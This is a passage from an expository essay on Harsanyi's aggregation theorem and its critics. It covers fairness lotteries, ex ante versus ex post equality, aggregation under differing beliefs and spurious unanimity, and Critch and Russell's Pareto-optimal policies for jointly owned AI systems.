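Mongin and Pivato point out that this form excludes egalitarian views based on the gaps between people. Suppose we could raise Ann from 2 to 4 by letting Bob fall from 9 to 6. Carol's well-being can't affect whether we should do this, because her term in the sum stays the same. An egalitarian who cares about gaps might want to know whether Carol is at 3 or at 9 before deciding. Harsanyi's assumptions rule out this view on every scale of well-being, but they leave room for prioritarianism.

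If we add impartiality, the function is the same for everyone. It determines both how much well-being a person should give up to avoid a risk and how much society should give up to avoid an inequality. The second column of the table gives the certain level of well-being that is as good for one person as an even chance of 10 or 0. The third gives the level that, if two people both had it, would be as good as 10 for one and 0 for the other.

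| Utility | One person facing a risk | Two people facing an inequality | Resulting view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $w$ | 5 | 5 | Utilitarianism |
| $\sqrt{w}$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | Prioritarianism |
| $w^2$ | 7.07 | 7.07 | Priority to the better off |

The columns match because both come from averaging the utilities of 10 and 0, over chances in one case and over people in the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this link makes the theorem significant even if it doesn't establish utilitarianism.

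The link creates a problem for prioritarians as well as utilitarians. Suppose a doctor has one patient, whose treatment affects nobody else. One treatment leads to a well-being of 3 for sure, and the other to an even chance of 10 or 0. A prioritarian who uses square roots must say that the sure 3 is better for the patient, although its expected well-being is 2 units lower. A prioritarian who thinks the patient should take the gamble, and that the worse off should get priority only in conflicts between different people, has to reject one of Harsanyi's axioms. A utilitarian must recommend the gamble, and would have to do so even if the safe treatment led to 4.9.

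Without impartiality, the functions can differ from person to person. Suppose Ann is neutral about risks to her well-being, and Bob's utility is the square root of his well-being. With equal weights, society adds Ann's well-being to the square root of Bob's, so an extra unit for Bob counts for less the better off he is, while an extra unit for Ann always counts the same. The difference arises only because Bob dislikes risk more than Ann does, which is an odd basis for deciding who has the stronger claim to help. Dietrich proposes that society instead adopt people's average attitude to risk, a view he calls risk-impartial utilitarianism.

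## Must collective choices obey the theorem's axioms?

A hospital has one kidney, and Ann and Bob both need it. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. The hospital can give it to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin. Their expected utilities sum to 1 in every case, so a society that ranks options by the equally weighted sum is indifferent among the three. Segal uses this case in *Randomization and Fairness* to present an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. Diamond thought the hospital should toss the coin, because this gives Bob a "fair shake".

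Diamond's preference for the coin toss conflicts with independence. Suppose society ranks "kidney to Ann" and "kidney to Bob" equally, and we mix a 50% chance of "kidney to Ann" into both. The first mixture still gives Ann the kidney for sure, and the second is the coin toss. By independence, society must rank these two mixtures equally as well. The Pareto principle doesn't apply here, because Ann prefers getting the kidney for sure and Bob prefers the toss.

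A slightly weaker theory of choice wouldn't help Diamond. Mongin and Pivato point out that the same indifference follows from statewise dominance, the rule that one prospect is better than another if its result is better however the uncertainty turns out. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, and an impartial society is indifferent to which.

Many people share Diamond's view. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives an example taken from the philosopher John Broome. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots, "the fairest mode" of choosing. Diamond's view assumes that the two people have equal claims. Amartya Sen noted in 1970 that this assumption requires comparing how well off people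 are, whereas adding up utilities does not. If Bob would be better off without a kidney than Ann would be with one, tossing a coin looks less fair.

### Harsanyi's replies

In a 1975 reply, Harsanyi rejected the idea that welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from the paper's subtitle. He thought a planner should follow the same rules of choice under risk as anyone else. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) he called those rules "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. Sen objected that this presupposes what rationality requires of a society, which is the question at issue.

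Independence is appealing in private decisions because only one result of a gamble will happen, so the others seem irrelevant to the value of that result. But if Ann gets the kidney after a coin toss, Bob has had a chance he wouldn't have had if it had simply been given to her. Diamond and Harsanyi disagree about whether that chance should matter once Bob has lost, and a general appeal to rationality can't settle the question.

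Harsanyi also argued that accidents of birth and life history are already a lottery over who ends up needing what, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal accept that a fair natural lottery can make an artificial one unnecessary, but they use this point against summing utilities. Suppose surgeons could swap organs between people at no cost or risk. When someone's kidneys fail, society could leave things as they are or force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap. The sum of utilities is the same either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Someone who cares about fair chances can say that a natural lottery has already taken place and that a second lottery would make things worse.

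### Writing fairness into the outcomes

Someone can prefer the coin and keep every axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) attributes versions of this idea to Broome, who includes fairness in each person's utility, and to the economist Peter Hammond, who treats how an outcome came about as part of the outcome. "Bob goes without after losing a fair toss" and "Bob goes without because the hospital passed him over" are then different outcomes. If being passed over lowers Bob's utility by 0.2, giving Ann the kidney outright yields a total utility of 0.8, and the toss yields 1.

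This makes the axioms much less demanding. The toss no longer mixes the two outright gifts, so independence doesn't apply to it, and Fleurbaey notes that the axiom "loses its bite". A planner could excuse almost any violation by finding some difference in how the outcomes arose. The theorem also requires society to rank every prospect, and some of the new ones make little sense, such as a 100% chance that Ann wins a fair toss.

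Someone must also justify the 0.2. Under the Pareto principle, fairness can count only through its effect on Ann's and Bob's utilities. If Bob cares only about getting the kidney, the planner has to claim that unfairness makes Bob's life worse in a way that his preferences don't reflect.

### A rule that favours the coin

Epstein and Segal change the axioms instead of the outcomes. They keep strong Pareto, continuity and expected utility for individuals, but replace society's independence axiom with two conditions:

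- Mixture symmetry: if society ranks p and q equal, it is indifferent between a lottery with a 1/3 chance of p and a 2/3 chance of q, and one with those chances reversed. The same holds for any other pair of chances.
- Randomisation preference: if society ranks p and q equal, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, society ranks a fair coin toss between them above either.

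They prove that society must then rank prospects by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, one containing squares and products as well as the utilities themselves. A version that treats Ann and Bob alike is

$$W = \lambda(U_A^2 + U_B^2) + 2U_A U_B$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are their expected utilities and $\lambda$ is at least 0 and less than 1. If $\lambda$ were 1, $W$ would be the square of $U_A + U_B$, which ranks prospects in the same order as the sum. A smaller $\lambda$ penalises differences between people's expected utilities. With $\lambda = 0.5$ we get:

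| Prospect | Ann's chance | Bob's chance | Sum | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney to Ann | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lottery that favours Ann | 75% | 25% | 1 | 0.69 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |

Unlike the sum, this rule also depends on how well off people are. Adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities would make "kidney to Ann" the best of the three, because Bob would then count as far better off than Ann.

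Critics of Diamond also objected that if a coin toss is fairer than giving Ann the kidney, then once the coin has selected Ann, the hospital should toss again, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal reply that Ann and Bob no longer have equal claims after the first toss. They show how a planner can account for this, using an example based on the product of two people's expected utilities, which is half of $W$ when $\lambda = 0$.

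Suppose society has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility. One unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 7, and the product is 49. Suppose Ann wins the toss and the planner reconsiders how to divide the money:

| Division of money after Ann wins | Product, ignoring the toss | Product, counting what would have happened if Bob had won |
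| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit each, as planned | 12 × 2 = 24 | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| Both units to Bob | 10 × 3 = 30 | 6 × 7.5 = 45 |

A planner who ignores the toss will break the plan and give Bob all the money. The last column averages each person's utility over both sides of the coin, and a planner who uses these averages will keep to the plan. For the same reason, this planner never wants a second toss for the kidney. The drawback is that the right decision now depends on events that could have happened but didn't. This seems reasonable for the kidney, since we would ordinarily say that Bob had his chance.

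Equalising chances can also lead to more deaths. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will spend far more to rescue identified victims than to prevent future deaths, even when prevention would save more people. Fleurbaey suggests that this partly reflects a concern for equal prospects, because a rescue helps those whose risk of death is much higher than everyone else's.

### Does a coin toss really give both a chance?

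Fleurbaey doubts that the toss makes the difference Diamond thought it did. If a device has the recipient's name written on it and we can read the name, an impartial planner doesn't care whether it is Ann's or Bob's. The planner should therefore not care if the name is illegible. A coin is much like this device, because the way someone tosses it already determines who will win. Fleurbaey concludes that the toss only creates an illusion that both patients can win. He thinks that if we still object to giving Ann the kidney outright, it may be because we suspect the hospital chose her for being "the niece of the king's butler". Once we learn that an earlier toss selected her, giving her the kidney outright is plausibly as good as tossing a coin.

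Diamond's supporters can agree about the earlier toss, since it gave Bob a chance too. But they can't accept that only the final distribution matters, which Fleurbaey assumes when he treats an impartial planner as indifferent to whose name is on the device, however the name got there.

### Equality before and after the toss

Harsanyi advised anyone who thought the sum was not egalitarian enough to give up the Pareto principle and keep the rules of rational choice. Some egalitarians have done so. The principle in his theorem applies ex ante, to people's rankings of prospects before the uncertainty resolves, while an ex post version applies only to the final outcomes. Suppose, for example, that in some cases a coin decides whether the hospital receives two kidneys or none.

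| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Equal chances? | Equal outcomes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outright | Ann | Ann | No | No |
| One by coin | Ann | Bob | Yes | No |
| Both or neither | Both | Neither | Yes | Yes |

The sum is the same for all three. Someone who cares only about equal chances ranks "one by coin" and "both or neither" equally, above "outright". If only equal outcomes matter, "both or neither" is best and the other two are tied. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that each row is better than the one above it, but an impartial society must reject two of Harsanyi's axioms to hold this view. Preferring "one by coin" to "outright" breaks independence, and preferring "both or neither" to "one by coin" breaks Pareto indifference, as in the concert ticket example.

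In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a family of rules that can produce this order. Each rule uses several sets of weights, and each set has a weight for every person on each side of the coin. A prospect's score is the lowest weighted average utility it gets under any of these sets. Mongin and Pivato work through one choice of weights, under which the three prospects score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They add that it isn't clear how to choose among the many rules in this family.

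Not everyone shares the intuition about "both or neither" either. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney noted in 1980 that many people want to avoid catastrophes, and would accept one certain death rather than a 50% risk of two. If patients without a kidney die, these people prefer "outright" to "both or neither", although "outright" treats Ann and Bob less equally before and after the toss.

### Overriding what everyone prefers

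The case against the ex ante Pareto principle is easiest to see when everyone slightly prefers a prospect that is sure to turn out very unequal. Mongin and Pivato give this example, in which the numbers are VNM utilities:

| Policy | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Each person expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide gap | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45 |
| Narrow gap | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the wide gap, so the Pareto principle requires society to choose it. But suppose a planner who cares about equality would choose 25 and 64 over 9 and 81 if the outcomes were certain. This planner would choose the narrow gap after learning how the coin had landed, whether heads or tails. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that the planner should therefore choose it now, because the planner already knows what they would choose if they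 knew who would be worse off. They apply the argument to policies that slightly lower everyone's expected value but greatly help those who end up worst off, and illustrate such choices with a 2009 decision about mammograms by the US Preventive Services Task Force.

Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion from welfarism, the view that policy should depend only on individual well-being. They argue that a welfarist should judge equality by final outcomes, and they show that any rule that does this and gives some weight to equality must sometimes reject a prospect that everyone prefers, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. Legal scholars who care about equality therefore have to give up either welfarism or that principle. In practice, judging by outcomes usually means spending more to guard against pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural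 disasters, which pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm the few they strike.

These arguments don't establish how far the planner should override people. The planner who adds the square roots of people's VNM utilities goes too far. That planner would give Ann and Bob 36 units each for sure rather than a 50% chance of 100 each and a 50% chance of nothing for either. Both would rather gamble, and they would end up equal either way, so equality gives no reason to stop them.

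Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each outcome into its equal-equivalent, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then maximise the expected equal-equivalent. If we still judge riskless outcomes by adding square roots, utilities of 9 and 81 are as good as 36 each, and 25 and 64 are as good as 42.25 each. The planner therefore prefers the narrow gap. In the gamble with equal results, the equal-equivalent is the utility both people get, so its expected value is 50 and the planner lets them take the gamble. This rule satisfies expected utility theory and follows unanimous preferences whenever people are certain to end up equally well off.

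But the rule can still interfere with a choice that affects only one person. Suppose Bob has 100 whatever happens, and Ann can have either 36 for sure or an even chance of 100 or nothing. Ann prefers the gamble. The sure option has an equal-equivalent of 64. The gamble has an equal-equivalent of 100 if she wins and 25 if she loses, which averages 62.5, so the planner forbids it. If Bob had 0 instead of 100, the planner would allow the gamble, because its average would be 12.5 and the sure option's equal-equivalent would be 9. Whether Ann may take the risk therefore depends on Bob's fortune, which seems hard to justify when the risk doesn't affect him.

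Defenders of the ex ante Pareto principle can appeal to cases like this one and ask whom the planner serves by choosing the narrow gap when Ann and Bob both asked for the other policy. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the principle on these grounds, as part of an ethics based on what other people need and want. But it describes the principle as a weaker link in Harsanyi's argument than expected utility theory.

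The full-information argument is also not entirely neutral, because Ann and Bob would stop agreeing if they learned how the coin would land, and the planner would have to take sides. A defender can say that they agree only because neither knows the outcome, and that the planner has no reason to suppose they do know it. This reply is stronger when similar choices recur than when a single decision could kill someone. Over many independent tosses, Ann and Bob would probably each get about 45 per toss under the wide-gap policy, and their totals would be nearly equal.

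*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* questions whether the principle has a definite meaning. Ann's prospects depend on how we identify her. "Ann" has an even chance of 9 or 81 under the wide-gap policy, but "whoever loses the toss" is certain to get 9. The paper favours a reading on which one policy is better for everyone only if it is better for them however we identify them. Whoever loses the toss does better under the narrow gap, so on this reading the principle no longer requires the wide gap. The principle also becomes too weak for Harsanyi's purposes, because he needs it to apply to Ann and Bob by name.

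All these cases assume that people agree on the probabilities. Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs raises a separate objection to the principle.

### When people can't decide

Harsanyi's axioms also require everyone to have a complete ranking. We can drop this requirement by giving each person a set of utility functions instead of one. The person ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if it has at least as much expected utility under every function in the set. If the functions rank two prospects differently, the person reserves judgment. Suppose everyone prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts, but nobody is sure by how much. They think a strawberry is as good as a gamble that gives them a banana with a probability somewhere between 30% and 60%, and a coconut otherwise. They will all take a strawberry over the gamble if the chance of a banana is 20%,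 but can't compare the two if it is 50%.

Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon extended the theorem to such people in 2015. According to the summary in Kurata and Nakamura's *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), the Pareto principle implies that each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of individual ones, with one function taken from each person's set. The weights can differ between society's functions. If one function has weights of 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob and another has those weights reversed, society may be unable to decide which of them should get the kidney. The theorem then still yields weighted sums, but no longer a single rate for trading one person's utility against another's.

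The Pareto principle also allows society to be more decisive than its members. A planner could declare that a strawberry is worth exactly a 60% chance of a banana, and so prefer the strawberry to a 50% chance of a banana, even though nobody else can compare the two. The principle doesn't forbid this, because it applies only when everyone has a ranking.

Kurata and Nakamura add a condition to prevent society from discarding people's doubts: if no individual ranks p at least as high as q, then society doesn't either. In the fruit example, nobody ranks either the strawberry or the 50% chance at least as high as the other, so society must reserve judgment too. Provided that there are two outcomes such that everyone is sure the first is better than the second, they prove that the condition holds exactly when, whichever utility function we pick from each person's set, society's set contains some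 weighted sum of the functions we picked. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's result restricts which functions society's set may contain. If everyone has the same set, as with the fruit, the two conditions together require society to adopt it.

### The theorem without expected utility

Dropping the expected utility axioms for society is not enough to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion. Fleurbaey replaces them with a weaker rule and still derives a variant of the theorem. The rule is that if two outcomes are equally good when certain, swapping one for the other as a possible result of a coin flip doesn't change how good the gamble is.

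David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas went further in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020). They start from a single ranking of the prospects an individual might face, which applies to everyone and so already contains interpersonal comparisons. This ranking may violate independence, continuity and completeness. The three kidney prospects show how their argument works:

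1. Exchanging Ann and Bob on one side of the coin makes no difference to society, so "outright" is as good as "one by coin".
2. Society is indifferent if each person's own prospect stays the same, so "one by coin" is as good as "both or neither".
3. When everyone is certain to share the same fate, society ranks prospects as an individual would. It therefore values "both or neither" as an individual values a 50% chance of a kidney.

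In general, society judges a prospect as an individual would if they had an equal chance of being in each person's position. This amounts to adding utilities with equal weights if individuals satisfy expected utility theory. Otherwise, there may be no utilities to add, but society is still indifferent to equality both before and after the toss. Diamond would reject step 1, and Adler and Sanchirico would reject step 2, so neither objection depends on the details of expected utility theory.

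Without independence, however, this rule can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose people prefer 50 units of some good for sure to a 60% chance of 100 units, but prefer a 30% chance of 100 to a 50% chance of 50. Many people's choices follow this pattern, which violates independence. Ann can have either the sure 50 or the 60% chance of 100, and Bob gets nothing either way. Averaging over the two positions halves the probability of each prize, so society compares a 50% chance of 50 with a 30% chance of 100 and gives Ann the 60% chance of 100. Ann would rather have the sure 50, and the choice makes no difference to Bob.

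## What happens when people hold different beliefs or discount the future differently?

Harsanyi's theorem allows people to have different preferences but assumes they all assign the same probabilities to outcomes. This assumption suits a coin toss to decide who gets a kidney, but many disagreements are about facts. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) put it in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, "Everyone wants peace and prosperity", but people have very different views about how to get there.

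To allow for such differences, economists use a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In this framework, a prospect lists an outcome for each possible state of the world, such as "a picnic if it stays dry, a soaking if it rains", without giving probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose ranking of prospects meets his axioms ranks them by expected utility, using their own utilities and probabilities. The ranking determines the probabilities uniquely, so we can say that Ann thinks rain is unlikely and Bob expects it.

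### Why different beliefs break the theorem

In 1995 Philippe Mongin tried to carry Harsanyi's theorem over to Savage's framework and found that it fails. For a society of two, following the account in Mongin and Pivato, the conditions are:

- Ann and Bob each satisfy Savage's axioms.
- Society satisfies them too.
- Society follows strong Pareto.
- Ann and Bob want different things, in the sense that neither one's utility is a linear function of the other's.

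No social ranking then meets all the conditions unless Ann and Bob have identical probabilities. Replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto leaves only forms of dictatorship, in which society copies one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

A two-state example shows the conflict. Suppose Ann thinks a dry day is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 10% likely, with rain otherwise. As in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference makes society's expected utility a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, but each person's expected utility now uses that person's own probabilities. With equal weights, improving the dry-day outcome by one unit for Ann adds 0.9 to the sum, while the same improvement for Bob adds only 0.1. One unit for Ann therefore counts as much as nine for Bob on dry days, and the reverse is true on rainy days.

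Savage's axioms rule this out because they require society to rank outcomes the same way whatever the weather. Changing the weights doesn't help, because it changes both rates of exchange by the same factor, so the dry-day rate stays 81 times the rainy-day rate. The rates match only if Ann and Bob have the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato note that with more than two people, some combinations of different beliefs and different utilities can avoid the contradiction.

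Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved an earlier impossibility result without using Harsanyi's theorem. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* studies procedures that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. It requires the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and to make Pareto-optimal decisions, meaning that no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. The only procedures that meet these requirements are dictatorial about beliefs, so the group always adopts the beliefs of one particular member.

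Weakening the axioms for society does little to avoid the impossibility. According to Mongin and Pivato, it remains even if statewise dominance replaces Savage's version of independence. Letting society rank outcomes differently in different states removes it, but then society's ranking no longer determines a unique set of probabilities.

If a developer's raters have different beliefs and there are enough options, a model that maximises a fixed-weight sum of their utilities will sometimes reject an option that every rater expects to be better. Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters agree.

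### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. For each, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Suppose each is 90% sure he will win. Each then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so both want to fight. If society applies the Pareto principle to their preferences, it must rank the duel above no duel.

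The table compares their own beliefs with beliefs they might share.

| Belief about who will win | First man expects | Second man expects | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each is 90% sure of himself | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both give the first man 90% | 0.4 | −4.4 | −4 |
| Both give each man 50% | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Both give the first man 10% | −4.4 | 0.4 | −4 |

Whoever wins, the two men's utilities add up to −4. The sum of their expected utilities is positive only when we use a different belief for each man, and those beliefs can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that society should stop it.

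This kind of agreement is called spurious unanimity, after Mongin's (2015) *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which was written in 1997. Mongin gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens of the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they see as backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life alone. Each group would oppose the bridge if it held the other's beliefs.

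Mongin argues that an observer who ranks options on society's behalf needs reasons for the ranking, and can draw them only from the citizens' preferences and the reasons behind them. The citizens want the bridge for conflicting reasons, so the observer has no basis for favouring or opposing it. He treats the question of who may decide separately. A unanimous vote can still give a government authority to build the bridge, even if it doesn't show that building it is better.

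Such cases are common in Savage's framework. Mongin shows that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, then there is an event that one thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. We can use that event to construct a bet that both will accept, because each expects to get the outcome they prefer.

Training data can contain the same kind of agreement. Suppose one rater from each camp prefers a chatbot's answer in favour of the bridge. Both comparisons raise the answer's score, and a developer can't tell from the data whether the two raters expect the same result. Knowing the weights wouldn't help. The developer would have to ask the raters what they expect the bridge to do.

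### Respecting agreement only where beliefs are shared

Gilboa and colleagues respond by restricting the Pareto principle. They call a prospect a lottery if its outcomes depend only on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. Society has to respect unanimous indifference between lotteries, but not between other prospects. The duel isn't a lottery, because the two men disagree about who will win. A game that kills one of them on the toss of a coin they both consider fair would be a lottery, and both would refuse to play.

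They prove that society meets this condition exactly when two things hold:

- Social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- Society's probability for every event is a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

The first follows from applying Harsanyi's theorem to the lotteries. The second is more surprising, since the condition doesn't specify how to combine conflicting beliefs. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks is 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between a bet that pays a prize if the event happens and one that pays the same prize if it doesn't, so society must be indifferent too, and must also think the event is 50% likely. The proof then shows that society's probability for any event depends only on the individuals' probabilities for it, and that the dependence is linear.

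If we weight the duellists' beliefs equally, they average 50%. If we also weight their utilities equally, society values the duel at −4 and prefers that it not take place. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, and the theorem doesn't determine either set. A developer could weight everyone's tastes equally but give a doctor's beliefs about a drug more weight than a patient's.

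This result is the most favourable to fixed weights, because it keeps them even when people's beliefs differ. But it requires utilities for outcomes that are separate from beliefs about which outcome will follow, and a rater's overall preference for an answer mixes the two.

#### Private information

The restricted condition can also go wrong. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, Ann and Bob initially give three possible states probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Ann then learns that the third state is false, and Bob learns that the first is false.

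| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's revised probability | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Bob's revised probability | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Average | 48% | 4% | 48% |

Suppose one option pays Ann and Bob 100 each in states 1 and 3, and another pays them 100 each in state 2. Each thinks the first option has a 96% chance of paying. They agree on that probability, so the options count as lotteries and society must prefer the first. But their combined information proves that state 2 is the true one, so only the second option will pay. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) treats this as another form of spurious unanimity, "complementary ignorance", because Ann and Bob agree only when neither knows what the other has learned.

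Averaging has a related problem when evidence arrives later. Suppose Ann thinks a hypothesis is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 50% likely, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. If they update first, they reach 94.7% and 66.7%, which average 80.7%. If we average first, we get 70%, which the evidence raises to 82.4%. Society's belief therefore depends on whether we combine beliefs before or after the evidence. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) considers a group that ranks options by expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It proves that, under a minimal Pareto requirement and continuity, such a group must combine values linearly but beliefs geometrically. In the example, Ann's odds are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 1. With equal weights, their geometric average is 3 to 1, which the evidence raises to 6 to 1. Updating before averaging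 also gives 6 to 1.

#### Other restrictions

Requiring people to assign exactly the same probabilities also excludes harmless agreement. Suppose a vaccine will make Ann and Bob each better off by 1 if it works and worse off by 1 if it fails. Ann thinks it has a 60% chance of working and Bob thinks 90%. Both want it, and their agreement doesn't seem spurious.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that accepts such cases. Everyone must prefer the option, and there must be a single belief that would justify that preference for everyone if they all held it. Any shared probability above 50% meets this condition for the vaccine. The duel fails because the first man's chance of winning would have to be both above five in six and below one in six. The test reflects the view that tastes can't be wrong, but that when a trade depends on incompatible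 beliefs, at least one party may be mistaken.

Another approach respects unanimity when people have the same tastes over the outcomes at stake, which also covers the vaccine. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) credits this common-taste Pareto principle to 2016 work by Danan and colleagues, in which each person has a set of probabilities instead of just one. The principle again leads to utilitarian aggregation of tastes, and each probability in society's set is a weighted average of probabilities from the individuals' sets.

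### Weights that follow the evidence

All these proposals restrict the Pareto principle. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) instead keep the full principle and let the weights change. They consider people or countries that jointly own an AI system and must agree on its policy, a rule for what the system will do after each thing it might observe. A policy is Pareto optimal in their sense if no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for another, judged by each owner's own beliefs.

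In their example, a robot divides a cake between its two owners, here called Ann and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

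A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights won't follow it. If the weights add up to 1, splitting the cake is worth 20, and giving all of it to one person is worth 30 times that person's weight. The robot therefore always splits the cake if both weights are below two thirds. If one person's weight is above two thirds, that person always gets the whole cake. At exactly two thirds, those two choices are worth the same, and the other person expects at most 20 however the robot breaks the tie.

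The right weights follow from how we calculate expected utility. Before the robot starts, a Pareto-optimal policy must maximise some weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, because mixing policies at random makes the set of achievable pairs convex, as in the geometric proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Each owner's expected utility averages over the possible observations, using that owner's probabilities. Once the robot has observed $o$, the part of the sum that it can still affect is therefore

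$$w_A P_A(o)\, E_A[u_A \mid o] + w_B P_B(o)\, E_B[u_B \mid o]$$

Here $w_A$ is Ann's initial weight, $P_A(o)$ is the probability she gave to the observation, and the last factor is her expected utility after that observation. The robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what it saw. If the robot's actions affect what it sees, we use the probability of the observations given those actions. When the owners have the same beliefs, every weight changes by the same factor, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

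Now suppose there are two cakes, one after the other, and both owners think the colours are independent. Their initial weights are 0.5 each. If the first cake is red, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Ann and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, so Ann has 90% of the total weight and gets the whole cake. The robot then sees the second cake:

| Colours | Ann's product | Bob's product | Ann's share of the weight | Second cake |
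| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, red | 0.405 | 0.005 | 98.8% | All to Ann |
| Red, green | 0.045 | 0.045 | 50% | Half each |
| Green, red | 0.045 | 0.045 | 50% | Half each |
| Green, green | 0.005 | 0.405 | 1.2% | All to Bob |

Ann and Bob each expect, by their own beliefs, 27 from the first cake and 27.9 from the second, a total of 54.9. Each would expect 54 if the robot treated each cake as a separate bet, and 40 if it split both cakes. The robot is in effect settling bets between its owners, and the stakes carry over from one cake to the next.

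A chatbot that gives only one answer per prompt also makes an observation first, because it reads the prompt. Suppose two groups share a chatbot with equal initial weights. The first expects 60% of prompts to be medical, and the second expects 30%. The weights should be 2 to 1 in favour of the first group on medical prompts, and 7 to 4 in favour of the second on other prompts. Each group gains influence on the prompts it considers more likely than the other group does. If training gives the groups the same weights on every prompt, they may miss a trade that both would accept.

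### Would the parties keep the bargain?

Bob has reason to regret the deal once the first cake turns out to be red. He has received nothing, and he still thinks the second cake is 90% likely to be green. Under the policy he expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 from the second cake, but he would get 20 if the robot split it whatever its colour. Ann expects 29 from it under the policy, so she won't renegotiate. The deal holds only if Bob can't withdraw, or if withdrawing would lose him more than he gained. Critch and Russell expect such contracts to make negotiations more successful "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after its bets are settled.

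Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and looked at how the losing party's prospects change. The agent moves around a grid with two goals. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 0.2 probability of failing and sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

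When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second party had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%, while the first party had given them 100%. When moves could fail, the first one failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

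At each point on these paths, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations under the losing party's own beliefs to estimate how much reward that party still expected. The second party's expected reward fell sharply only when the agent turned away from goal 2, while the first party's fell as soon as the first move failed. Desai and colleagues warn that such parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment measures this temptation but doesn't let the parties act on it.

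The bargain itself is also questionable. When the robot gives the whole cake to one person, total utility is 30, whereas splitting it would have made it 40. No shared belief about the cake's colour would lead both owners to prefer the bet. Their agreement is therefore as spurious as the duellists', and a robot that followed a Pareto-optimal policy for the duellists would not stop the duel.

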